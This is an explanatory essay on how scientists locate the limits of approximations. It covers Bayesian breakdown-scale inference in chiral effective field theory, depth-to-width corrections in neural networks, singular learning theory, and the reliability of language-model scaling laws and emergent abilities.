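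The nucleon's mass shows how the inference works. The first step is to calculate it order by order. With the constants that Ekström and colleagues use, the terms at the physical pion mass are

869.5 + 85.8 − 15.2 − 2.2 = 937.9 MeV

and the measured mass is 939 MeV. The three corrections are the M², M³ and M⁴ terms. (There is no term proportional to M.)

The second step is to extract the coefficients by writing the series as

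869.5 MeV × (1 + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + c₄Q⁴ + …)

Since Q contains Λ_B, each candidate value of Λ_B gives different coefficients.

| Candidate Λ_B | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 MeV | 0.32 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 500 MeV | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 MeV | 5.1 | −6.5 | −6.7 |

At 500 MeV they are of order one. At 250 MeV they shrink, because the corrections fall faster than powers of Q. At 1,000 MeV they are all larger than five.

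The third step expresses the assumption of naturalness as a probability. Ekström and colleagues treat the coefficients as random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero with a width c̄, and give a probability of about two thirds to c̄² being between ⅓ and 3. What the calculation actually provides is the factor multiplying Mⁿ, which is b_n = c_n/Λ_Bⁿ. If c_n follows the bell curve, the probability density of b_n is

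p(b_n) = Λ_Bⁿ/(√(2π) c̄) × exp(−b_n²Λ_B²ⁿ/(2c̄²))

For a given b_n, this is largest when |b_n|Λ_Bⁿ = c̄, which means the coefficient has its typical size. A much larger Λ_B would require an improbably large coefficient, and a much smaller one would require an unlikely coincidence to make the coefficient tiny.

The last step is to multiply these probabilities for all the known orders, average over c̄, and apply Bayes' theorem, which requires a starting probability for Λ_B. Ekström and colleagues allowed values from 3.5 to 5,560 MeV and gave equal weight to every doubling within that range.

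The coefficients also contain logarithms of the pion mass, which complicates the estimate. If Λ_B is 491 MeV, c₄ is −2.1 for a pion mass of 10 MeV, −0.4 at 139 MeV and +0.1 at 302 MeV. Ekström and colleagues used the series at the lowest and highest of these masses. Adding points in between left the most probable scale unchanged but made the result look more precise than it was, because the method treats coefficients at neighbouring masses as independent evidence even though they are nearly the same.

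### Do the error bands hold up?

The same assumptions give an estimate of the error from stopping the series early. If the omitted coefficients resemble the known ones, the next correction should be roughly Q times the last. In *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory* (2018), Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl tested such estimates on neutron-proton collisions. A 68% error band calculated at one order should contain the next order's result about 68% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. They checked this for the total cross section at 17 energies and three successive orders. With the breakdown scale of 600 MeV that Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner had proposed, the success rates matched the stated percentages within the expected scatter.

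They then compared the bands with a standard analysis of scattering measurements, and the success rates were again about right. This test is not fully independent, because the constants in the nuclear force had been fitted to the same analysis. It is better evidence for the estimated size of the errors than for the theory's ability to predict new data.

The check can also fail. For these calculations, physicists have to smooth out the nuclear force at short distances, over a length they choose. When Melendez and colleagues used 0.9 femtometres, the coefficients varied without an obvious pattern. At 1.1 and 1.2 femtometres, they were alternately large and small, so the error bands were too narrow at one order and too wide at the next. For the longest smoothing length, the inferred scale was partly below the momenta in the calculation, which would make Q greater than one. Melendez and colleagues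 declined to take a breakdown scale from these versions of the force. Nobody could run a similar check on the naturalness argument for the Higgs mass, because it had no series of corrections to compare.

In a simpler theory, the breakdown scale is fairly obvious in advance. At very low energies physicists can leave out pions as well and describe nucleons that interact only on contact. The pion is then the lightest omitted particle, so the theory should fail at around the pion mass, 139 MeV. Ekström and colleagues report that earlier Bayesian work put the most likely scale at approximately this value. The agreement is only rough. *The breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory in the three-nucleon sector* (2025) gives a slightly lower scale for collisions involving three nucleons than for those involving two, and the 68% intervals for the two scales don't overlap at the highest order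 calculated.

### The nucleon's mass and its axial coupling

Besides the nucleon's mass, Ekström and colleagues studied its axial coupling, g_A, which helps determine how fast a free neutron decays. They used two published sets of constants for g_A.

| Quantity | Λ_B (MeV) | 68% interval (MeV) | Q at 139 MeV | Q⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axial coupling, first set | 251 | 201–271 | 0.55 | 0.094 |
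| Axial coupling, second set | 211 | 181–231 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Nucleon mass | 491 | 401–551 | 0.28 | 0.0064 |

For comparison, the 600 MeV breakdown scale from nucleon scattering gives Q = 0.23 and Q⁴ = 0.0029 when momenta are no larger than the pion mass.

The factor-of-two difference in Λ_B becomes a factor of 15 in Q⁴, or 29 with the second set of constants. Both series stop at M⁴, so the first omitted term is of order Q⁵. This term is about 0.2% of the leading term for the nucleon's mass, but 5% or 12% for the axial coupling, depending on the set of constants. If the coefficients are one, the terms in the mass series fall below 1% at Q⁴. The terms for the axial coupling fall below 1% only at Q⁸ with the first set of constants and Q¹² with the second, far beyond what anyone has calculated.

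The M³ term causes the problem. It is 1.7% of the leading term in the nucleon's mass, but 31% in the axial coupling with the first set of constants. To produce a term that large, a breakdown scale of 491 MeV would require a coefficient of about 14, while a scale of 251 MeV would require 1.8.

Physicists have long blamed the Delta resonance, a short-lived excited state of the nucleon that is only about 290 MeV heavier. A nucleon can briefly turn into a Delta by emitting a pion and turn back by absorbing it. The version of the theory that Ekström and colleagues used doesn't include the Delta, so the Delta's effects have to enter through the measured constants. This can work well only if the pion mass is small compared with 290 MeV, but it is 139 MeV, nearly half as large. Ekström and colleagues say the low scale for the axial coupling appears to be related to the Delta. They are right to be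 cautious, since their calculation doesn't isolate the Delta's contribution.

The Delta is missing from the series for the nucleon's mass too, yet that series converges much better. How much an omitted particle matters depends on how its effects combine in the quantity being calculated. Two constants from pion–nucleon scattering, −6.63 and 4.01 in units of 1/GeV, produce most of the large M³ term. They enter the axial coupling as twice the second minus the first, so they reinforce each other and give 14.65. When the weak force acts on two nucleons together, they enter as twice the second plus the first, so they largely cancel and give 1.39.

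So chiral effective theory has no single limit for everything it is used to calculate, much as an AI system can be reliable at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Hu, Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Bayesian truncation errors in equations of state of nuclear matter*, found different limits even for two kinds of dense nuclear matter. Their checks of the error bands favoured a breakdown scale of 660 to 720 MeV for pure neutrons and 480 MeV for an equal mixture of neutrons and protons.

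### Weaknesses of the method

Nobody has proved that the coefficients should be of order one. The constants in the theory may be natural, but a coefficient in the series for a particular quantity is often a complicated combination of them. Physicists must therefore verify the assumption in each application, according to Melendez, Furnstahl and colleagues (2019) in *Quantifying Correlated Truncation Errors in Effective Field Theory*. They also show that a short series can mislead. In an artificial example with Q = 0.5 and random coefficients, the third correction was often larger than the second by chance. Ekström and colleagues had only three corrections for each quantity, though they report that reasonable changes to the starting probabilities made little difference.

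They also kept the constants fixed at their published values. A full analysis would infer the constants and the breakdown scale together, including the uncertainty in both. The gap between 251 and 211 MeV gives some idea of how much the constants matter.

The choice of nuclear force can matter more. *Assessing Correlated Truncation Errors in Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials* (2024) puts the scale between 500 and 700 MeV for one modern version of the force. *Assessing Convergence Patterns Across Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials* (2025) includes estimates from 700 to 1,300 MeV for other versions, each with an error of about 7%. The estimates differ by much more than these errors, so the errors can't be the whole uncertainty.

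An imprecise breakdown scale can still be good enough for estimating errors. *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (Barlucchi, Gnech and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the reaction that starts most of the Sun's energy production. This reaction is too rare at solar energies to measure in a laboratory. The best breakdown scale ranged from 450 to 800 MeV across seven versions of the nuclear force, and the team adopted an average of 550 MeV. They calculated the strength of the reaction with an uncertainty of 0.6%, including the disagreement between versions. If the next correction is about Q times the last, lowering the scale from 800 to 450 MeV makes the estimated error 1.8 times larger, which is tolerable when the last correction is small.

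In *Naturalness scale inference in chiral perturbation theory and chiral logarithms*, Hassanzadeh, Hoferichter and colleagues (2026) call the scale this method infers a naturalness scale, meaning the value of Λ_B that makes the coefficients look natural. It need not be the pion mass at which successive corrections become equally large, because parts of a correction can cancel at one pion mass and not at another. For the pion's decay constant, the inferred scale varied from 660 to 934 MeV depending on the pair of pion masses they used. Treating the logarithms as separate terms removed the need to choose masses and gave 908 MeV, but they still found that the scale depends strongly on the quantity studied.

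Even if the breakdown scale Λ_B were known exactly, the useful range would end below it. At M = Λ_B all the terms are about the same size, and Ekström and colleagues note that the theory stops being useful well before that. If the first omitted term is Q⁵ and the tolerance is 1%, the pion mass has to be below 0.4 Λ_B, which is 195 MeV for the nucleon's mass and 100 MeV for the axial coupling. On this estimate, a calculation of the axial coupling to order M⁴ is not accurate to 1% at the real pion mass.

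### What the inference did not need

For nuclear forces, physicists have had the successor theory, QCD, since the 1970s, and lattice calculations can check the chiral series against it. But the inference of Λ_B uses only the terms of the series and constants measured at low energies, not QCD. Physicists had even worked out chiral symmetry, which determines the form of the series, from the behaviour of pions before they had QCD.

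Fermi's theory gave physicists much less to work with, because G_F fixed only the leading term. In chiral effective theory the corrections are already available, and their constants reflect effects of the Delta. Physicists can see signs of the breakdown in the corrections' slow convergence, without calculating at the pion mass where the series fails. Some responded to these signs as early as 1991 by arguing for adding the Delta to the theory, long before anyone attached a probability to the breakdown scale.

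The physicists also knew which particle was missing, since experimenters had found the Delta in the 1950s. The pion, which the simpler contact theory omits, was familiar too. These cases therefore show that the method can recover a roughly known limit, but not how well it would work if the omitted particle were unknown and had little effect on the first few terms.

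## Wide neural networks: an expansion parameter inside AI

Nuclear physicists estimated a limit from the size of successive corrections. Theorists have done something similar for artificial neural networks, the systems behind nearly all of modern AI, with the advantage that engineers wrote the networks' exact rules. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, starts from a solvable, idealized network and adds corrections. Their size depends on the network's depth divided by its width.

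### Width, depth and weights

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the signals from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Common choices are ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers, counted here without the input and output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples.

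GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 700 gigabytes. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, points out that someone with all the weights could run the model on any input but would struggle to explain its output. Theorists therefore try to describe networks with fewer variables, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of the positions of its molecules.

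One way to begin is to expand the trained network's output around the random starting weights:

f(θ*) = f(θ) + (θ* − θ) df/dθ + ½ (θ* − θ)² d²f/dθ² + …

Here θ stands for the starting weights and θ* for the trained ones. The series has infinitely many terms, each term is random because the starting weights are random, and θ* depends on everything that happened in training.

### Why infinite width helps, and what it leaves out

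All three difficulties disappear if the layers are infinitely wide. Each neuron then adds up so many random contributions that their sum follows a bell curve exactly, and the terms from the second derivative onwards drop out. A network with one hidden layer shows why:

f = (1/√n) × (sum of the n neurons' contributions)

At the start the contributions have random signs, so they add up to about √n, and the factor 1/√n keeps the output near one. But in training, the changes can all push in the same direction. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by nδ/√n, or δ√n. To change the output by one, each contribution needs to change by only 1/√n. This is 1% for 10,000 neurons and goes to zero as the width goes to infinity. In this regime, which researchers call lazy, the output becomes a linear function of the weights, and theorists can solve for the result exactly if training minimizes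 the squared error.

But a lazy network learns no new internal features. In a real image-recognition network, early layers learn to respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or whiskers. In the lazy limit, every hidden neuron keeps responding to what it responded to at the start, and training only changes how the network combines these responses. The lazy limit leaves out feature learning much as the leading term for a gas leaves out viscosity.

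Roberts and Yaida restore feature learning by calculating the first correction, proportional to 1/n. This correction requires the first three derivatives of f, and the result now depends on the learning algorithm, as it does in practice.

### Where the depth comes in

A short calculation for untrained ReLU networks shows why the corrections depend on depth as well as width. If they were simply of order 1/n, any network with thousands of neurons per layer would be very close to the limit.

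Suppose the sums in one layer follow a bell curve with variance K, which measures the strength of the signal. After the ReLU, the squared signal averages K/2. Engineers give the weights a variance of 2/n, so that the next layer again has variance K on average. With finitely many neurons, though, the actual value differs from K by chance. The fourth power of the signal averages 3K²/2, so the squared signal has a variance of 3K²/2 − K²/4 = 5K²/4. Adding up n neurons, each multiplied by 2/n, gives a variance of 5K²/n. The next layer starts from the altered strength and adds a fluctuation of its own, so after L layers

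relative variance of the signal's strength = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1 ≈ 5L/n

The approximation on the right holds when L/n is small. Roberts and Yaida find the same pattern in general, with a correction of νL/n, where ν is 5 for the ReLU, 2 for a network with no fixed function, and ⅔ for tanh.

Take two ReLU networks, each with 5,000 hidden neurons.

| | 5 layers of 1,000 neurons | 50 layers of 100 neurons |
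| --- | --- | --- |
| L/n | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| First correction, 5L/n | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Exact relative variance | 0.0253 | 10.5 |

For the wide network, the first correction is accurate to about 1%, and the signal's strength typically varies by 16% from one random start to the next. For the narrow network, the first correction is too small by a factor of four, and the typical variation is more than three times the average strength. Most random starts of the narrow network give a signal much weaker than average, and a few give one that is far stronger.

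Roberts and Yaida describe three regimes. When L/n is close to zero, the infinite-width solution describes the network decently, but the network behaves as if it were shallow and learns no features. When L/n is small but not negligible, the theory with one correction is accurate and includes feature learning. When L/n is much larger than one, networks behave chaotically and differ so much from one initialization to the next that no common description applies.

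To locate the boundary more precisely, they ask how much one half of the output neurons reveals about the other half in an untrained network. This quantity first grows with L/n, and the next correction then reduces it. It is largest at

L/n = 4 / ((20 + 3 × number of outputs) ν)

For a network with ten outputs, such as one that recognizes handwritten digits, this gives 0.016 with the ReLU and 0.12 with tanh. A ReLU network 1,000 neurons wide should therefore have at most about 16 layers, and a tanh network about 120. In the table, the wide network's ratio of depth to width is below both values, and the narrow network's is far above both.

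These thresholds are rough. At the maximum, the second correction is always two thirds as large as the first, so the series is already converging badly at the point used to locate the limit. Roberts and Yaida consider the estimate justified as long as νL/n is small there, and with ten outputs that ratio is 0.08. They also say they checked all their formulas by experiment, but they chose not to print the comparisons.

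### Connections that skip a layer

Roberts and Yaida derived these results for multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer feeds only the next. Engineers had already found that very deep networks of this kind do worse than shallower ones, even on the training examples. They also already had a remedy, the residual connection, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015 and which adds a copy of a layer's input to its output.

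Let γ be the factor that multiplies the copy, so that γ = 0 gives the plain network. To keep the signal's average strength constant, the variance of the weights must fall from 2/n to 2(1 − γ²)/n. Putting the ReLU into Roberts and Yaida's equations then gives

ν = (1 − γ²)(5 − γ²)

With γ² = 0.9, ν falls from 5 to 0.41, so a network can be twelve times as deep before the first correction reaches the same size. By Roberts and Yaida's criterion, however, residual connections are a disadvantage in networks shallow enough not to need them.

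Suitably scaled residual connections can even remove the dependence on L/n. In the plain ReLU network, the fluctuations vanish if the width goes to infinity before the depth, but grow without limit if the depth goes first. Hayou (2023) proves in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* that the order of the two limits does not affect how similarly an untrained residual network responds to two different inputs, provided the contribution of each layer shrinks suitably as the depth increases. The formula for ν suggests why. If 1 − γ² is 1/L, the total fluctuation is about 4/n whatever the depth, so the small parameter is 1/n instead of L/n. The parameter that determines where the approximation breaks down therefore depends on how engineers connect the layers.

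### An infinite network that learns features

The lazy regime comes from the factor 1/√n. With a factor of 1/n instead, a change of δ in every neuron's contribution changes the output by only δ. To change the output by one, each neuron's contribution must change by about one, however many neurons there are. The features therefore change even in an infinitely wide network.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how several groups found this second limit, first in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. By 2021, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others had extended it to any depth. Researchers call this regime "rich" and now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. The first infinite-width theory was wrong about features because of how the limit was taken, not because of infinite width itself.

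The choice matters at finite width too. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, with L/n unchanged, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell.

Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate (the size of each step in training) falls as networks get wider, but under the rich scaling it stays nearly constant. Tests with transformers, the design behind current language models, confirmed this, so engineers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well, because real models are nowhere near infinitely wide compared with the amount of data. Infinite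 depth also has two scalings, which lead transformers to different solutions, and it's not yet clear which matters more.

Many theorists believe that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size saves money but generally makes performance worse. That seems to contradict Roberts and Yaida, in whose theory feature learning requires a nonzero L/n. The rich limit removes most of the conflict, because networks in that limit learn features even at infinite width. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. It would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

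### The argument for a learning mechanics

Simon and his thirteen co-authors conclude from five lines of evidence, including the infinite limits, that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. Another line of evidence comes from simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. For example, a network without the ReLU learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks also often learn simple things first. The authors also point to progress in separating the effects of settings such as the learning rate from everything else. They also note that very different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs, for example, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The authors acknowledge that how alike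 two networks are inside depends on how one measures it.

The remaining line of research concerns simple empirical laws. Some relate a model's error to its size, and another concerns a threshold in the learning rate η. Suppose the error near a minimum is a parabola with curvature s. Each training step then multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights should swing back and forth across the minimum, moving farther from it each time. In experiments on three kinds of image network, the curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the error kept falling. The parabola gives the right threshold but doesn't correctly predict what happens there, because it omits terms that push the weights towards flatter regions.

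Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be "humble", meaning that it should state where it breaks down. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the large ones. If they're right, the theory would apply to the systems people most want to understand. But they offer this as a goal and don't propose a general parameter for the boundary.

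They also answer several reasons for thinking such a theory impossible. Some critics object that decades of work have not produced one. The authors reply that the successful systems are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that sciences usually take decades to develop. Other critics say that large language models are far too complicated. The authors agree that a complete account will take a long time, but argue that partial theories of the components are already useful, and the rule for learning rates supports this. Some say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and the authors think it needs both. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. The authors doubt that AI would do so in isolation, and add that some human oversight of AI will be necessary and that a theory people can follow would help with it.

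These replies make a theory seem possible, which is less than the paper's title claims. Some of the open problems it lists are very basic. Nobody has a general solvable model of a network that is nonlinear in both its weights and its data. Researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature, and no theory of what natural images and text have in common that makes them learnable. Theorists also can't reliably derive the exponents in the laws that relate error to size.

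### Exact for infinite data, uncertain for real data

A theory can be exact in a limit without giving any idea of its error at realistic sizes. Dmitry Vaintrob makes this objection to singular learning theory in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Sumio Watanabe's theory concerns an idealized learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and uses data to decide which remain plausible. With N data points, the plausible settings are roughly those whose error is within 1/N of the minimum. Their share of all settings shrinks approximately as 1/N^λ, and the theory derives λ from the shape of the error near its minimum. For a single weight w, λ is ½ if the error is w² and ¼ if it is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom. Such unusually flat minima are called singular.

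Vaintrob accepts that the result is exact when N is infinite, but he worries that a tiny imperfection changes the answer. Suppose the error is w⁴ + 0.001w². Close to the minimum, where w² is below 0.001, the second term is larger, so the exact theorem gives λ = ½. But the learner needs about a million data points to get that close, and with far fewer it behaves as if λ were ¼. Real networks have a great many weights and imperfections of this kind, and Vaintrob says the amount of data needed to guarantee the theory's prediction could grow exponentially with the number of weights.

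Vaintrob concedes that such worst cases often don't occur, so he gives two examples where he thinks the theory does fail. The first is a network that learns arithmetic on a clock face. Experiments confirm the predictions of a different approximation, in which the main contribution comes from all the neurons together and not from any singular minimum. The second is the factorization of a large weight matrix into two smaller ones, a common way to adjust a model with less computation. Here the theory needs a clear gap between the singular values that matter and those that are practically zero. Real weight matrices don't seem to have this form of scale separation. Their singular values fall off gradually, roughly as 1/i^0.4 for the i-th largest, so the hundredth is only 0.4% larger than the next. Vaintrob reports that the theory then gets even the rate of change with N wrong, although he leaves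 out most of the mathematics. He still values the theory as a source of intuition, and thinks many of the measurements its supporters make are useful without it.

For plain networks, the first correction to the infinite-width limit estimates the limit's error at any given size.

### Training and conduct

L/n is the closest formal counterpart in AI to the Knudsen number. But it marks where a calculation about a network and its training is reliable, not where a person's expectations about the finished system are. L/n would be the same for a network trained on chess games and one of exactly the same shape trained on medical records. It also stays the same from one answer to the next within a single system. GPT-3 has 96 layers and is 12,288 neurons wide, a ratio of about 0.008. As a transformer, it would need a different threshold from a plain network, but no threshold could separate its right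 answers from its wrong ones, because the ratio is the same for both.

The Knudsen number is useful to engineers because they use the fluid equations, but people don't use the infinite-width approximation to predict how a chatbot will behave.

A theory of training might still help predict conduct, since the trained weights determine what a system does, but the practical obstacles are large. Roberts notes that the number of quantities needed to describe an infinitely wide network's output grows as the square of the number of training examples, and that with the first correction it grows as the fourth power. For 10,000 examples, that means about 10¹⁶ quantities. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they consider these the two most distant ways to study a network. They place mechanistic interpretability,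 which tries to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks, between the two and compare it to biology. They hope it will connect them, though it remains largely qualitative.

Most of the quantities that follow simple laws in their account are averages over many weights or many examples. Even a very accurate average may not be enough to predict whether a model will delete the wrong file in a particular case.

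## Training loss and task length: empirical laws of AI performance

Engineers often rely on formulas that no theory explains. Simon and colleagues put neural scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size, data or computing power, in the same class as Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Hooke's law fails beyond the spring's elastic limit. The formula doesn't include that limit, so engineers find it by stretching samples until they stay deformed.

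Researchers have fitted two formulas of this kind to language models. One predicts a model's average error in guessing text. The other relates the model's chance of finishing a task to the time a person would need to do it.

### A law without a scale

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical p of e⁻², or about 14%.

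Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. When there was plenty of text and computing power, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary, and N_c is 8.8 × 10¹³. They found similar laws for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

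Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of 5%. The reduction is the same from one million weights to two million as from one billion to two billion. A power law has no characteristic scale in this sense, so nothing in the formula indicates that the law is about to stop holding. In the pendulum's series, by contrast, the first correction grows with the swing and so indicates when the approximation is getting worse.

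N_c is only the model size at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1, though it looks like a scale. Measuring the loss in bits instead of nats makes N_c 124 times larger without changing anything about the models. Kaplan and colleagues note that its value also depends on how the text is split into tokens, and therefore has no fundamental meaning.

They did know the law had to end somewhere. It predicts a loss that falls towards zero, which no model can reach because text is partly unpredictable. But their measurements showed no bend, so they could not read off where the law ended. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why this loss follows a power law.

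### Two laws that contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues found a limit by combining two of their laws. With a larger computing budget C, engineers can train a larger model or train it on more text. In these experiments, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27.

On this plan, the law for computing power predicts that the loss falls as C^−0.050. The law for data gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of text. Because the amount of text grows so slowly, that minimum falls only as about C^−0.026. At a large enough budget, the loss predicted from computing power is therefore lower than the minimum given by the law for data.

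Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² weights, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. (A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.) They concluded that the laws must break down at or before this point. They also conjectured that it might mark the best performance transformers could reach, in which case 1.7 nats per token would be an estimate of how unpredictable the text really is.

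They warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the paper's constants support that warning. It contains two slightly different formulas for the amount of text, 2 × 10¹⁰ C^0.27 and 4 × 10¹⁰ C^0.26. The first puts the crossing at about 11,000 petaflop-days and the second at about 106,000. On a logarithmic graph the two laws are nearly parallel lines, so a small shift in either moves the crossing a long way.

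The crossing was several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, came much closer, with about 3,640 petaflop-days of training compute.

### The Chinchilla revision

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, based on more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, each roughly as the square root of the computation used. With ten times the computation, a developer following Kaplan's rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text, while one following the new rule would increase both by a factor of 3.2.

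They tested this against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the benchmarks they tried.

The revision almost removes the contradiction. If the text grows as C^0.5, Kaplan's data law falls as C^−0.048, practically in parallel with the C^−0.050 of the law for computing power, and the crossing moves to a budget nobody will ever have. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula in which it cannot occur:

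L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that remains with unlimited weights and data. Since A/N^0.34 is positive, a finite model's loss is always above the minimum for its data.

So the crossing revealed an error in the fits rather than a limit on transformers, which kept improving well past it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 with about 440,000 petaflop-days of computation, some 40 times the amount at the crossing. Also in 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the error by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting it. They found that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start for small models, and used the same training settings at every size.

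Like the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, Fermi's theory contradicted itself at a point that could be calculated, and began to fail well before that point. Hoffmann and colleagues could see that Kaplan's rule was wrong in experiments of at most 35 petaflop-days, hundreds of times less compute than at the crossing. But the limit in Fermi's theory was much more certain, because it relied on the rule that probabilities add up to one. Kaplan and colleagues compared two fitted curves, so an error in either could create a limit that wasn't there.

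The constant E gives the law a scale, because it sets the point where further growth stops being worthwhile. But its value is an extrapolation too. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got 1.82 nats instead of 1.69. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two fits predict nearly the same loss, 1.97 in the refit and 1.94 in the original. But the loss could still fall by 0.16 according to the refit and by 0.25 according to the original.

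*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares several such laws on a single graph. Their slopes are similar between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations but diverge strongly outside that range. Most of the models used in the paper's own fit fall within the range, so the laws agree best where measurements constrain them and people need them least.

### When the slope changes

Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula with explicit breaks in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023). With one break it reads

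y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error and x is the model's size, data or computing power. Below d the error (apart from the constant a) falls with exponent c₀, and above d with exponent c₀ + c₁. The number f controls how gradual the change is. On most of the image and language tasks they tried, this formula extrapolated better than the alternatives.

The parameter d is a characteristic scale, which a pure power law lacks, but someone still has to measure it. How early that is possible depends on f. For a model a tenth of the way to the break, with c₁ = 0.1, the break already lowers the error by about 1% if f = 1, which a careful experiment might detect. If f = 0.2, it lowers the error by only two parts in ten million, which no experiment on language models could detect. Caballero and colleagues accept that nobody can predict a sharp break from data that stop well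 short of it.

The loss may gradually depart from the original scaling law as models grow. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* splits the loss into three parts and finds that only one follows a power law, while the others hardly change with model size. The part that shrinks accounts for most of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, so the total should fall more slowly than the original law predicts.

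Still, the law for loss predicts well within its range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models (e raised to the power of the loss) has improved over time, and has proposed using this to judge the pace of development.

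### From loss to benchmark scores

Users care about loss only if it predicts something they want. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvements in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which technologies are behind it.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results for 46 tasks to check how often benchmark scores follow a smooth law. Scores improved predictably on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different set of text, could also change the pattern. The percentage depends on which tasks and models are included, and these models were small by current standards,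 but the results show that loss can follow a reliable law even when scores on some tasks do not.

Even the direction of a trend can change. A public contest in 2022 and 2023 collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested a model trained with five times as much computing power as any in the contest, and only four of the eleven tasks still got worse with size. On six others, scores fell at first and then rose as models grew. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong direction for those six, just as the fluid equations do for gas in a very narrow channel.

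### Are sudden gains an artefact of the metric?

Another paper by Wei and colleagues (2022), *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had started a dispute about sudden jumps in ability. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In typical examples, such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stay near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

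Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability when a test gives no partial credit. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, which would barely show on a graph. As p rises from 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 35%.

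"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the apparent jumps in performance became smooth curves. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

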